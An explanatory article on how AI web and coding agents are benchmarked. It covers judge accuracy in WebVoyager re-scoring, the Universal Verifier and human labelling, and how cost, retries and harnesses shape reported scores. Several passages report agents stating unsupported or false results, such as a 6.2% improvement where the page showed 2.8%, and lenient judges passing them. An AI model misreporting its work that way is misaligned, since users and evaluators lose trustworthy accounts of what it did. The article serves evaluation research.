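Their revision followed an audit in which two people checked each of the 643 original tasks. More than 75 tasks had fixed dates, many of them now in the past. Teams had moved these dates forward differently, which affects difficulty because a later date may require an agent to click through more months in a calendar. Some instructions were misleading, such as one to "book" a hotel when the agent only had to find one. About 15% of the tasks asked for facts that a model might already know or could find with a simple search, such as the men's 100-metre record. Agents could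 also leave the intended website and look for the answer elsewhere.

Emergence WebVoyager has 535 tasks, each of which names the website the agent must use. A script sets the dates in tasks relative to the day of the test. The team replaced easy questions with harder ones and wrote success criteria for every task. A person may solve a CAPTCHA for the agent. The agent may retry after an outside problem, such as a website outage, but not after its own mistake. Operator completed every task on Apple's website and 35% of those on Booking.com.

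*CUA eval extra information* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's grading method, which the audit lists as unknown. OpenAI used the automatic protocol with GPT-4o, removed 35 broken tasks and allowed up to 200 steps. It warned that scores from different teams might not be directly comparable, because websites change and teams remove different tasks.

The 18-point gap between the two scores is therefore not a measure of GPT-4o's leniency. If Operator had completed all of the easy questions in the original test, removing them would lower its score from 87% to about 85%. About 10% of the tasks in the new set need deeper reasoning, longer navigation or information that changes. If Operator had failed all of these, its score would fall to about 76%. That last assumption is extreme, but it shows that the change in tasks could account for more than half of the gap.

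The rule about websites would lower the score further, while the help with CAPTCHAs should raise it. The live websites had also changed between the two tests. GPT-4o probably also passed some failed runs, since the WebVoyager judge passed many in other studies. Measuring how much this contributed would require comparing GPT-4o's verdicts with human labels on the same Operator runs.

### How the Universal Verifier works

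Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, re-scored the same runs. In April 2026 they released the Universal Verifier, a judge designed to catch false claims and find evidence in the middle of long runs. It gives each run a process score, which measures how well the agent worked, and a yes-or-no outcome verdict on whether the user got what they asked for.

If an agent finds the right product but a login page stops it from adding the product to the cart, it can receive full marks for process as long as it reports the problem, even though the outcome is a failure.

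The verifier first has a model write a rubric from the task alone. In early versions, one call both wrote and scored the rubric, and the model tended to choose criteria that the run already met. Models also added requirements that the user hadn't mentioned. In one task, an agent had to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket prices and links, and the agent failed with 5 points out of 9. With the improved rubric, it received 5 out of 6 and passed.

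The process score is the number of points earned divided by the number available:

process score = points earned on applicable criteria ÷ maximum points on applicable criteria

A score of at least 0.8 counts as a success. Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. For example, if the user asks for the price of a window seat on a flight that does not exist, the price criterion does not apply.

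The criteria should also be independent, so that an agent does not lose points twice for one mistake. One agent had to find the boy-band member with the longest surname and report his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for reporting Timberlake's net worth. The outcome was still a failure because the final answer was wrong.

Next, a model rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, and the verifier keeps the most relevant screenshots for each. WebJudge rates screenshots against the task as a whole, so it may leave out a page that matters for only one requirement.

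The verifier scores the rubric first from the text of the agent's actions and then with the screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's claims. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, although the page it had opened gave 2.8%. The verifier also fails claims for which it finds no evidence, whereas WebVoyager's prompt instructed the judge to accept them.

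A separate pass looks for side effects that could not have been anticipated when the rubric was written. For example, a user asked an agent to compare shipping options for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the shopping cart.

The last step is to decide whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The guidelines assume that users will forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for inventing a fact or adding a warranty they did not ask for. They also allow the agent to book a table through a different website, unless the user insisted on a particular one.

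### Changing the model or the design

To test the verifier, the team built CUAVerifierBench, two sets of human-labelled runs by Microsoft's small web agent, Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled 140 runs on WebTailBench, Microsoft's own benchmark. Annotators managed by Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for agents, labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web, with at least two people per run. The *Fara-7B* documentation lists 154 runs in the public version of the in-house set, so other teams may not reproduce the published figures exactly.

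The table compares the judges with the human labels for outcome:

| Judge and judge model | False pass rate, 140 runs | False fail rate | Kappa | False pass rate, 106 runs | False fail rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
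| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

On the 140 runs, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in the WebVoyager judge cut the false pass rate from 0.45 to 0.10 but raised the false fail rate from 0.24 to 0.44. Changing the model lowered WebJudge's kappa. Rosset's team concludes that the verifier's advantage comes from its design and not from a better model.

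The verifier's design improved its agreement with people, but the near-zero false pass rate that the paper emphasises also depended on using a strict model. The team also ran the verifier on the 140 runs with older models. With GPT-4o, its kappa was 0.53, compared with 0.31 for the WebVoyager judge using the same model. With o4-mini, its kappa was 0.59, compared with 0.44 for WebJudge. However, the verifier still passed 36% of the failed runs when it used GPT-4o.

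With GPT-5, the verifier passed 5% of the failures and rejected 21% of the successes, with a kappa of 0.72. With GPT-5.2 in the same experiment, it passed none of the failures but rejected 28% of the successes, with a kappa of 0.68. GPT-5.2 would be safer for selecting runs to train an agent on. There is a good case for GPT-5 when publishing a pass rate, although kappa varied by several hundredths between repeats with identical prompts.

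The paper's results also conflict with Yue's experience at Browser Use, where simple prompts worked best and complex rubrics made verdicts indecisive. Both results can be true, because Rosset's team found that poorly written rubrics caused many errors and that better ones accounted for about half of the improvement in kappa. Neither team tested the other's judge on its own labelled runs.

### Re-scoring the WebVoyager runs

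The team then applied the verifier to runs by Fara-7B and by an agent built on GPT-5. For each benchmark, the table compares the verifier's score with the usual judge's score.

| Benchmark | Agent | Usual judge | Verifier, process | Verifier, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 49.0% | 37.9% |
| | GPT-5 agent | 90.6% | 79.4% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
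| | GPT-5 agent | 62.0% | 64.9% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| | GPT-5 agent | 62.5% | 63.5% | 39.9% |

On WebVoyager, changing the judge lowered the GPT-5 agent's success rate from 90.6% to 71.0% and Fara-7B's from 74.6% to 37.9%. The agents, tasks and dates were the same, so the whole difference comes from the judge, unlike the gap between Operator's two scores. The GPT-5 agent's lead grew from 16 to 33 points. This fits the pass-rate formula, in which wrong passes narrow the gap between agents.

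Much of the difference may come from the two judges' opposite rules about unsupported claims. The verifier recorded 0.82 hallucination errors per WebVoyager run for Fara-7B and 0.42 for the GPT-5 agent. These errors include invented claims and claims that contradict the evidence. An agent that answers correctly from memory without opening the right page would pass under WebVoyager's prompt, but the verifier could fail it for lack of evidence. Whether that counts as a judging error depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure.

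The lower scores may also be inaccurate, because the verifier rejects about a third of successful runs. Correcting Fara-7B's 37.9% with the verifier's error rates on the 140 WebTailBench runs by Fara-7B raises it to about 55%. The same correction raises the GPT-5 agent's score to 104%, which is impossible, so the verifier probably rejects a smaller share of that agent's successes on WebVoyager than those error rates suggest.

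Correcting both judges' scores for their error rates on the 106 runs gives similar estimates of Fara-7B's success rate. The original judge's score falls from 74.6% to 52%, and the verifier's rises from 37.9% to 49%. The close match may be luck, because the margins of error are roughly 35 and 20 points, respectively, and the 106 runs come from a different benchmark. Still, Fara-7B's real success rate is more likely to lie between the two published scores than at either one.

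Browserbase's announcement about Fara-7B offers some separate evidence that LLM judges are too lenient on this benchmark. Browserbase says it had people check every run on an updated set of 595 WebVoyager tasks. They found that many runs reported as successful for UI-TARS, another small agent, were incomplete or wrong. Browserbase is a Microsoft partner and sells services for this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

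Microsoft still publishes the higher kind of score. *Fara-1.5* (2026), the technical report on its next group of models, includes WebVoyager among its three main web benchmarks. The announcement, *Fara1.5*, by Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, reports 86.6% for the 9-billion-parameter model, based on "automated evals", compared with 73.5% to 80.2% for models of similar size. Rosset and Awadallah co-wrote both the verifier paper and this announcement. Using an older judge keeps the score comparable with those of earlier models, but the re-scoring gives reason to doubt that the model completes 86.6% of the tasks.

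The documentation for WebTailBench is also unclear about which kind of score is published. Microsoft made the verifier the benchmark's official judge and says that Fara-7B's published scores are based on outcome. But the published WebTailBench score of 38.4% is much closer to the process score in the verifier paper (39.6%) than to the outcome score (23.2%). The difference between the process and outcome scores is larger than the gaps between many agents.

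### Human labels before and after the verifier's reasons

Rosset's team reports that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. The 140 in-house runs are weak evidence for this because the experts who labeled them followed the same success guidelines as the verifier, and the first author used those runs to improve the verifier's prompts over 32 experiments. WebJudge and the WebVoyager judge used different definitions of success and were not tuned on these runs, so part of their disagreement with the labels may come from the difference in definitions.

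The team also had an AI agent, Claude Code, continue the work on the same runs. It kept only changes that raised kappa without raising the false pass rate. This rule penalizes wrong passes more than wrong failures, which is reasonable when the approved runs will be used to train an agent, but it biases a published score downwards.

The 106 Browserbase runs should be a better test, since outside annotators labelled them. The annotators first labelled each run after seeing the task, the verifier's unscored rubric and the run itself. They then saw the verifier's scores and verdict and could revise their labels. The comparison of judges uses the labels from this second stage.

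| | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Runs people passed (implied by the published rates) | about 28% | about 16% |
| Verifier's false pass rate | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Verifier's false fail rate | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Kappa between verifier and people | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Kappa between annotators | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The verifier rejected 62% of the runs that annotators had judged successful before seeing its verdicts. Its kappa with the annotators was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators. Raw agreement was almost the same, at 79% between the verifier and the annotators and 79.6% between annotators, but most of the runs were failures, which favours a strict judge. The paper's claim therefore holds for kappa only after people have read the verifier's reasons.

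Individual annotators changed 34 outcome verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure, which may mean that the verifier found real mistakes. One annotator had passed an agent that was looking for the cheapest used Porsche 911 meeting certain conditions. The agent had set the right filters, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car in the results. In another run, the agent had found a list of neighbourhood maps but never given it to the user.

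The annotators may also have deferred to a detailed and confident explanation. The study can't separate the two effects because no annotators reviewed the runs a second time without seeing the verdict. Another useful check would be to show annotators equally detailed arguments for passing the runs that the verifier had marked as failures.

Labels that people have revised after reading a strict judge's reasons can also make a lenient judge look worse. About 13 of the 106 runs changed from success to failure overall. If WebJudge had passed all of them, its false pass rate would be about 0.30 with the original labels, instead of 0.40 with the revised ones. The verifier would still pass far fewer failures than WebJudge.

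### What "human judgement" refers to

An expert on Rosset's team at Microsoft also disagreed with some of the human labels in AgentRewardBench. The expert re-examined 30 runs that Lù and colleagues had labelled as successful and that had ended within the step limit, and rejected 8 of them (27%). This figure is the share of success labels that the expert considered wrong. Rosset's paper calls it a false positive rate, but that term usually means the share of failed runs that were labelled as successful.

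In one of the eight runs, Lù's annotators and the expert disagreed over a small detail. The task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent opened a mattress advertisement illustrated with a screenshot. The annotators accepted this, but the expert rejected it because the screenshot came from a phone.

The 27% error rate is based on only 30 runs, so its margin of error is about 16 points either way. The expert reviewed only runs labelled as successes, so the review could lower the pass rate but not raise it. If the same share of all the successes in AgentRewardBench were wrong, the human pass rate there would fall from 27% to about 20%. Strict judges such as WebJudge with o4-mini, which passed 16% of runs, would look much more accurate, and lenient judges would look less accurate.

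Any figure for agreement with "human judgement" should therefore come with an explanation of how people reached their verdicts. On the 106 Browserbase runs, the same people passed 28% before reading the verifier's reasons and 16% afterwards. The first figure includes mistakes they later recognised, and the second was partly influenced by the judge it is supposed to test. To test a judge, it is better to start with labels collected before anyone sees its verdict. A second group could then check each disputed fact without knowing which side the judge took.

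More detailed instructions can make people agree more often. Akkil's annotators, who were given written criteria and acceptable answers for each task, agreed on 95.9% of verdicts, compared with 79.6% for the Browserbase annotators before they saw the verifier's reasons. The tasks and agents also differed, so the criteria may not explain the whole gap. High agreement shows only that people applied the criteria in the same way. In all of these studies, the graders judged requests that someone else had written and had to guess what that person would have accepted.

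## Why cost is reported beside success

A team can often raise an agent's pass rate just by spending more. The agent can try each task several times, take a majority vote among its answers, reason for longer or run on a more expensive model. Even if the judge makes no errors, readers who don't know the cost cannot tell whether a higher pass rate comes from a better design or from more spending.

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of completing any task, and each attempt costs 10 cents. It also has a reliable check, such as a set of software tests, so it can stop as soon as an attempt works. If *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *k* is the maximum number of attempts, then

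pass rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

average number of attempts = [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ] / *p*

The table also shows a second set of tasks. The agent has a 60% chance of succeeding on half of them and no chance on the rest, so its first attempt still succeeds 30% of the time.

| Attempts allowed | Equal tasks: pass rate | Cost per task | Half impossible: pass rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $0.10 | 30% | $0.10 |
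| 2 | 51% | $0.17 | 42% | $0.17 |
| 5 | 83% | $0.28 | 49% | $0.33 |
| 10 | 97% | $0.32 | 50% | $0.58 |

On the equal tasks, allowing five attempts raises the same agent's pass rate from 30% to 83% for less than three times the money. Each solved task costs 33 cents however many attempts the team allows. On the other set, the team keeps paying for attempts at tasks the agent can never complete, so the cost per solved task rises from 33 cents with one attempt to $1.17 with ten.

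Suppose a rival agent adds a planning stage and completes 60% of the equally difficult tasks at 40 cents per task. That is twice the original agent's single-attempt success rate, but the original agent completes 66% at 22 cents per task if it is allowed three attempts.

Retrying also makes a bad check more harmful. Suppose the agent instead relies on an LLM judge that passes 80% of successful attempts and 15% of failed ones. With up to five attempts at each of the equally difficult tasks, the judge will accept an attempt on 88% of tasks, but the agent will have completed about 62%. If the benchmark uses the same judge, and the judge gives the same verdicts again, the published pass rate will be 88%.

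### Complex coding agents against simple retries

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued that agent evaluations should control for cost. They tested three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem comes with a few example tests that an agent can run on its code, and a separate set of tests determines whether the code is correct.

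The three agents respond to failed example tests in different ways. LDB debugs the code, Reflexion has the model reflect on what went wrong before it tries again, and LATS searches through alternative solutions. The team compared them with a single call to a model and with three simple strategies:

- "Retry" asks the same model again, up to five attempts in all, until the code passes the example tests.
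- "Warming" does the same but makes the model's output more random on later attempts.
- "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones when the code fails.

The team ran every agent five times. The table gives the average accuracy, the lowest and highest of the five results, and the average cost of attempting all 164 problems.

| Agent | Accuracy | Range | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
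| GPT-3.5, single call | 73.9% | 72.0–76.2% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | 84.1–85.4% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, single call | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% | $1.93 |
| LDB, GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as debugger | 91.0% | 89.0–92.1% | $2.19 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2% | 92.1–93.9% | $2.45 |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0% | 91.4–92.7% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% | $3.90 |
| LDB, GPT-4 | 93.3% | 92.1–94.5% | $6.36 |
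| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% | $134.50 |

Warming was as accurate as the best elaborate agent, LDB with GPT-4, for well under half the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and was less accurate. On average, neither LATS nor Reflexion beat a single call to GPT-4. A leaderboard that listed only accuracy would show LATS at 88%, but not that it cost about 70 times as much as the single call, which scored higher.

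Escalation cost a seventh as much as a single GPT-4 call but was less accurate, because some code from the cheaper models passed the example tests and then failed the final ones.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning, debugging and reflection may still help on harder programming tasks. In their experiment, GPT-4 already solved about 90% of the problems in one call, which left little room for improvement, and the example tests made retrying unusually effective. They object that the papers introducing these agents had not compared them with simple retries, so nobody knew where the gains came from. They got similar results when they repeated the experiment with older versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

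Benchmark scores are usually meant to compare systems. Kapoor's team argues that controlling cost matters in these comparisons even to people who do not care about money, because retrying raises accuracy without any scientific advance. A researcher who only wants to know whether any system can solve a particular problem may see no reason to limit spending, since one success at any price answers that question.

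A system's ability may also have no fixed limit to measure. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, solved almost no problems on its first attempt, more than 15% with 1,000 attempts and more than 30% with a million. A problem counted as solved if one of the system's ten best answers was right. A claim about that limit therefore has to include the number of attempts or the budget at which the test stopped.

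### The accuracy-cost frontier

One way to compare agents on cost and accuracy is to plot them with cost on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. An agent is on the accuracy-cost frontier, or Pareto frontier, if no other agent is both cheaper and at least as accurate. On HumanEval, a single GPT-4 call was cheaper and more accurate than Reflexion, so Reflexion is off the frontier. The GPT-4 call is on it because every cheaper option was less accurate.

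Kapoor and colleagues use a stricter version, which only keeps agents that no mixture of two others can beat. A mixture sends each task to one of two agents at random. If it sends a share *w* of the tasks to agent A and the rest to agent B, its average results are

cost = *w*·cost of A + (1 − *w*)·cost of B

accuracy = *w*·accuracy of A + (1 − *w*)·accuracy of B

As *w* goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves along the straight line between the two agents on the plot. Anyone who can run both agents can therefore get any result on that line.

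For example, sending 76% of the HumanEval problems to warming and 24% to escalation would cost 0.76 × $2.45 + 0.24 × $0.27, or $1.93. The expected accuracy is 0.76 × 93.2% + 0.24 × 85.0%, or 91.2%. A single GPT-4 call also costs $1.93 but scores 89.6%, so it is not on the stricter frontier. This frontier is the upper edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points.

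The argument holds only if averages are all that matter. A company processing a million similar documents could reasonably use a mixture. A hospital might not want chance to decide which patients get the more accurate agent, so a single agent just below the line could still be its best choice.

Random variation also affects which agents are on the frontier. LDB with GPT-4 is on it because its average accuracy was 0.1 percentage points (about a sixth of one problem) higher than warming's. LDB could easily drop off the frontier if the experiment were repeated. A buyer would have no good reason to pay $3.91 more for that difference.

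Measuring cost also lets designers work on reducing it. Kapoor's team modified DSPy, a tool that chooses worked examples to include in a model's prompt, to search for prompts that were short as well as accurate. On questions that require finding several Wikipedia articles, this cut the running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama 3 70B. Accuracy was at most about two points lower than with the standard versions of DSPy, and with GPT-3.5 it was slightly higher.

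### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In October 2025, many of the same researchers published *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each.

Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of research papers. It cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5. The team did not run it on Online-Mind2Web because they estimated that this would cost about $20,000.

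A cheaper model often came close to a more expensive one. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%. Whether three more points are worth about five times the price depends on how a failed analysis would affect the user, which no benchmark can measure.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, in seven of the nine benchmarks. It was among the cheapest models, at $0.10 per million input tokens, and the frontier always includes the agent with the most successes per dollar, even if it completes few tasks. Being on the frontier therefore does not make it the best agent in those seven benchmarks. For example, a very cheap agent that completes 20% of tasks can be on the frontier but would not help a user who needs 80% done.

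The team did guard against one version of this problem by adding a point for an agent that does nothing, with zero cost and zero accuracy. Suppose one agent completes 5% of tasks at $1 per task attempted, and another completes 40% at $2. Using the second agent on half the tasks and skipping the rest would complete 20% at an average of $1 per task, so the first agent is not on the frontier even though it is cheaper.

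Longer reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy either. The team compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In 21 of them, accuracy was the same or lower with more reasoning. The paper's abstract describes this as reasoning "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. If the setting made no difference, chance alone would produce a lower score about half the time, and some ties. The result is therefore evidence that paying for more reasoning often did not improve accuracy, but not that more reasoning made agents worse. The higher setting for the Claude models was also only 4,096 tokens, so the study did not test very long reasoning.

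High costs also make scores less certain, because teams cannot afford to repeat the tests. On average, one evaluation cost $13 on ScienceAgentBench and more than $450 on Online-Mind2Web. Running each evaluation five times, as Kapoor's team did on HumanEval, would cost $65 and more than $2,250 per agent.

### Prices change, and tokens give a different ranking

A dollar figure can suddenly go out of date. The price of OpenAI's o3 model fell by 80% after its release, and companies may charge different prices for running the same model. Token counts do not depend on prices, so they might seem a better measure.

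Tokens from different models do not cost the same. Suppose agent A uses 200,000 tokens per task at $2 per million, and agent B uses 100,000 at $10 per million. B uses half as many tokens but costs $1.00 per task, compared with A's $0.40. If B's token price falls by 80%, B will cost $0.20 per task and become the cheaper agent, although neither agent has changed.

In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues plotted accuracy against tokens, but in only one when they plotted it against dollars. Someone who saw only the dollar chart would miss that the model sometimes used tokens efficiently but had a high price.

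In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed publishing input and output token counts along with the dollar cost, so that readers could recalculate the cost at current prices, and they built a simple web page for doing this. Recalculation solves most of the problem with changing prices, as long as the benchmark has kept the token counts. The 2025 leaderboard uses prices from 24 September 2025, makes them easy to update, and charts both tokens and dollars. Artificial Analysis also publishes costs beside its benchmark scores.

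The choice of measure also depends on the reader. A researcher who wants to know whether a new way of building models works better can reasonably compare computing power instead of money, because a large company's discounts are irrelevant to that question. A company choosing an agent cares about the price it will pay, and a proxy for price can mislead it. Mistral once advertised a model with a chart that replaced cost with active parameters, the parameters a model uses to process each token. By that measure, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 13B cost about the same, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

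A correct dollar figure can still mislead if people would use the agent differently from how the benchmark runs it. NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, asks a model all its questions about a book at once, so the model processes the text only once. A reader would probably ask one question at a time. Searching the book for relevant passages would then cost less than a twentieth as much as giving the model the whole novel for each question, with roughly equal accuracy. Under NovelQA's procedure, searching costs half as much as giving the model the whole novel, which greatly understates its cost advantage.

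### The same model can cost several times more in another harness

The harness affects how many tokens a model uses. It sends the model instructions and tool descriptions, determines how much earlier work to resend at each step, and may stop a run. Two teams using the same model with different harnesses can therefore report very different costs.

Kapoor and colleagues report that running all of Online-Mind2Web cost $171 with GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness and $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser Use, though their accuracies differed by only two percentage points. WebJudge's scores differed from human scores by 3.8 points on average in its original tests, so judging errors alone could reverse a two-point lead, but they could not explain a ninefold difference in cost. The example does not show how much of the extra cost came from Browser Use, because the model changed along with the harness.

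Measuring the harness's effect requires keeping the model the same. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Work Agents*, cite a study, *HarnessTax*, which found that costs can differ substantially between harnesses even when success rates are close. Liu and Han (2026) give detailed figures in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models in three coding harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs and programmed tests check the result. They also repeated identical runs to measure how much scores vary by chance.

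The table shows the first runs of four models on the 45 hardest tasks. Each cell gives the average cost per task, followed by the number of tasks solved.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest cost ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | ¥1.81, 22 solved | ¥0.97, 20 solved | ¥0.56, 18 solved | 3.2 |
| HY4-Preview | ¥2.86, 23 solved | ¥4.13, 26 solved | ¥2.41, 21 solved | 1.7 |
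| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ¥0.98, 21 solved | ¥1.02, 22 solved | ¥0.66, 19 solved | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.42, 36 solved | $0.39, 37 solved | $0.39, 38 solved | 1.1 |

In all four rows of the table, the number of tasks solved differs by five or fewer. Switching the harness changed the result on 13% of these tasks in a typical comparison, the same rate as running the same harness again. Switching the model changed it on 26%. With 45 tasks, the study would have detected a real 13-point difference only about half the time, so the table cannot rule out moderate effects. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons.

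A second GLM-5.3-Flash run confirmed the gap in cost. Over the two runs, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could be due to chance. The cost per solved task was ¥4.28 in Claude Code and ¥1.36 in OpenCode.

Part of the reason is that Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But the harness with the shortest instructions is not always the cheapest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Because each step resends the growing history, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens.

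Other studies disagree about which harnesses cost more. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a success cost 5 to 30 times as much in Claude Code as in Pi, a smaller harness, at similar success rates. In *Harness or Model?* (2026), an independent harness cost 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as the harnesses from the models' own makers. Both results can be right, since the models and tasks also differed, but they make it unsafe to assume that a product's cost on one benchmark will carry over to another.

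The largest gap is in token use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task, while pass rates for the same model differed by at most eight points. The difference in cost may be smaller, because many providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. The pattern extends beyond coding. In *A²E* (2026), nine harnesses had similar success rates on DeepSearchQA, a research benchmark, but their token use varied almost tenfold.

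### When the harness changes the score as well

A more expensive harness sometimes has worse results. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 60.3% of Terminal-Bench 4 tasks for $4.66 each in the Pi harness, but 52.4% for $19.94 each in DSH. The percentages are consistent with a set of 63 tasks, in which case it would have completed five more tasks in Pi. That lead could be luck, but the fourfold difference in cost is less likely to be.

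A harness can also make a large difference to success, especially when the model's context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of context and compared two versions of a harness on 169 SWE-bench tasks. The agent solved 43 tasks when the harness sent the full conversation, and 72 when it shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent got stuck. Liu and Han's models could usually fit much more text, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

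An even larger gain comes from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles in which a system must work out how one coloured grid turns into another. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) tested four designs on the same 400 public puzzles, all using DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning mode off. A single prompt solved 15.5%, and a prompt asking for step-by-step work solved 30%.

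The third design had several agents describe the pattern in a puzzle and others write programs to reproduce it. Software tested each program on the examples that came with the puzzle. This design solved 57.5% of the puzzles for $0.25 each, with two answers allowed per puzzle. The fourth design could also look for new patterns when its programs failed, and it solved 67.3% for $0.62 each.

The third design cost 43 cents per solved puzzle and the fourth cost 92 cents, but these averages don't show how much the fourth design's additional successes cost. It cost $37 more per 100 puzzles and solved 9.75 more of them, so each extra solution cost about $3.80. That may still be cheap compared with earlier systems. One scored a reported 77.1% at an estimated $2.56 per puzzle, and another 79.6% at $8.42, though with different models and possibly different puzzles.

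The ARC results show that an elaborate harness can help far more than the ones on HumanEval did, but not how much of the improvement comes from its design and how much from making more attempts. The third design writes several programs and uses the examples to choose among them, much as the simple HumanEval strategies use example tests. Separating the effect of design from that of extra attempts would require giving the single prompt the same 25-cent budget and the same check, and none of the four designs includes that comparison.

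## What a cost figure contains, and what judging costs

Most of what an agent costs is the price of its calls to a language model. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. They usually charge more for output, the text a model writes, than for input, the text it reads. Output includes the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Many providers discount cached input, the text a model has recently processed. The cost of one run is therefore

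run cost = sum over all calls of (new input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price) + paid tools + machines

and cost per task is the average over all runs.

The discount matters because agents resend their history at every step. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, 2026) reports the token counts of an agent that built a computer model of a power converter in 153 calls. Its input totaled 13.95 million tokens, of which only 478,000 were new. The team ran the language model on its own hardware and paid no provider. The table prices these tokens at the Claude Sonnet 4.5 rates that Dev and colleagues listed in March 2026, assuming that cached input costs a tenth of the normal price.

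| Part | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 478,000 | $3.00 | $1.43 |
| Cached input | 13,472,000 | $0.30 | $4.04 |
| Output | 102,300 | $15.00 | $1.53 |
| Total | | | about $7 |

Without the caching discount, the run would cost $43, so anyone who recalculates a cost from total input tokens without knowing the cached share could be wrong by a factor of six.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a commercial model, completed the same task with 440,000 input tokens, 92% of them cached, and 6,200 output tokens, which would cost $0.32 at the same rates. The comparison is rough because models divide text into tokens differently, but it shows that a low price per token does not guarantee a low cost per task.

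Prices also change between model generations. The September 2025 prices that Kapoor and colleagues used for Claude Opus 4.1 were three times the March 2026 prices for its successor, Claude Opus 4.5. With the same discount for cached input, the converter run would cost $35 at the older rates and just under $12 at the newer ones.

### Costs that are easy to leave out

Some agents need expensive machines as well as a model. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. They estimate that one 12-hour attempt by an agent built on OpenAI's o1 costs $400 in model calls. The $400 does not cover the computer with a graphics processor that the agent needs, or the second computer that reruns the agent's code to check that it works. They also gave each agent access to an OpenAI account with $1,000 in it, because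 some of the papers' experiments require paid models.

Teams also differ in how they treat crashed runs. Li and colleagues repeated any run that an infrastructure fault had stopped, and left the crashed run out of their results. This is a fair way to measure the agent, but a user would pay for the crashed run as well. Suppose a complete run costs $1, and 10 of 100 runs crash after spending $0.50 each. If the team repeats those 10, it pays $105 in total, so the cost per task is $1.05 with the crashed runs and $1.00 without them.

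A fault can also make an agent look cheaper. Kapoor and colleagues warn that some agents stop without reporting an error when they exceed a provider's limit on calls, and the benchmark then counts the run as a wrong answer. Such a run may end early, which lowers both the pass rate and the cost per task. The team also had to discard all its results for one customer-service harness because it discovered, after paying for the runs, that the harness's prompt contained examples from the benchmark.

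For readers to recalculate a cost, a team has to publish:

- the number of new input, cached input and output tokens for each model the agent used;
- the price of each, with the provider and the date;
- any charges for tools and machines;
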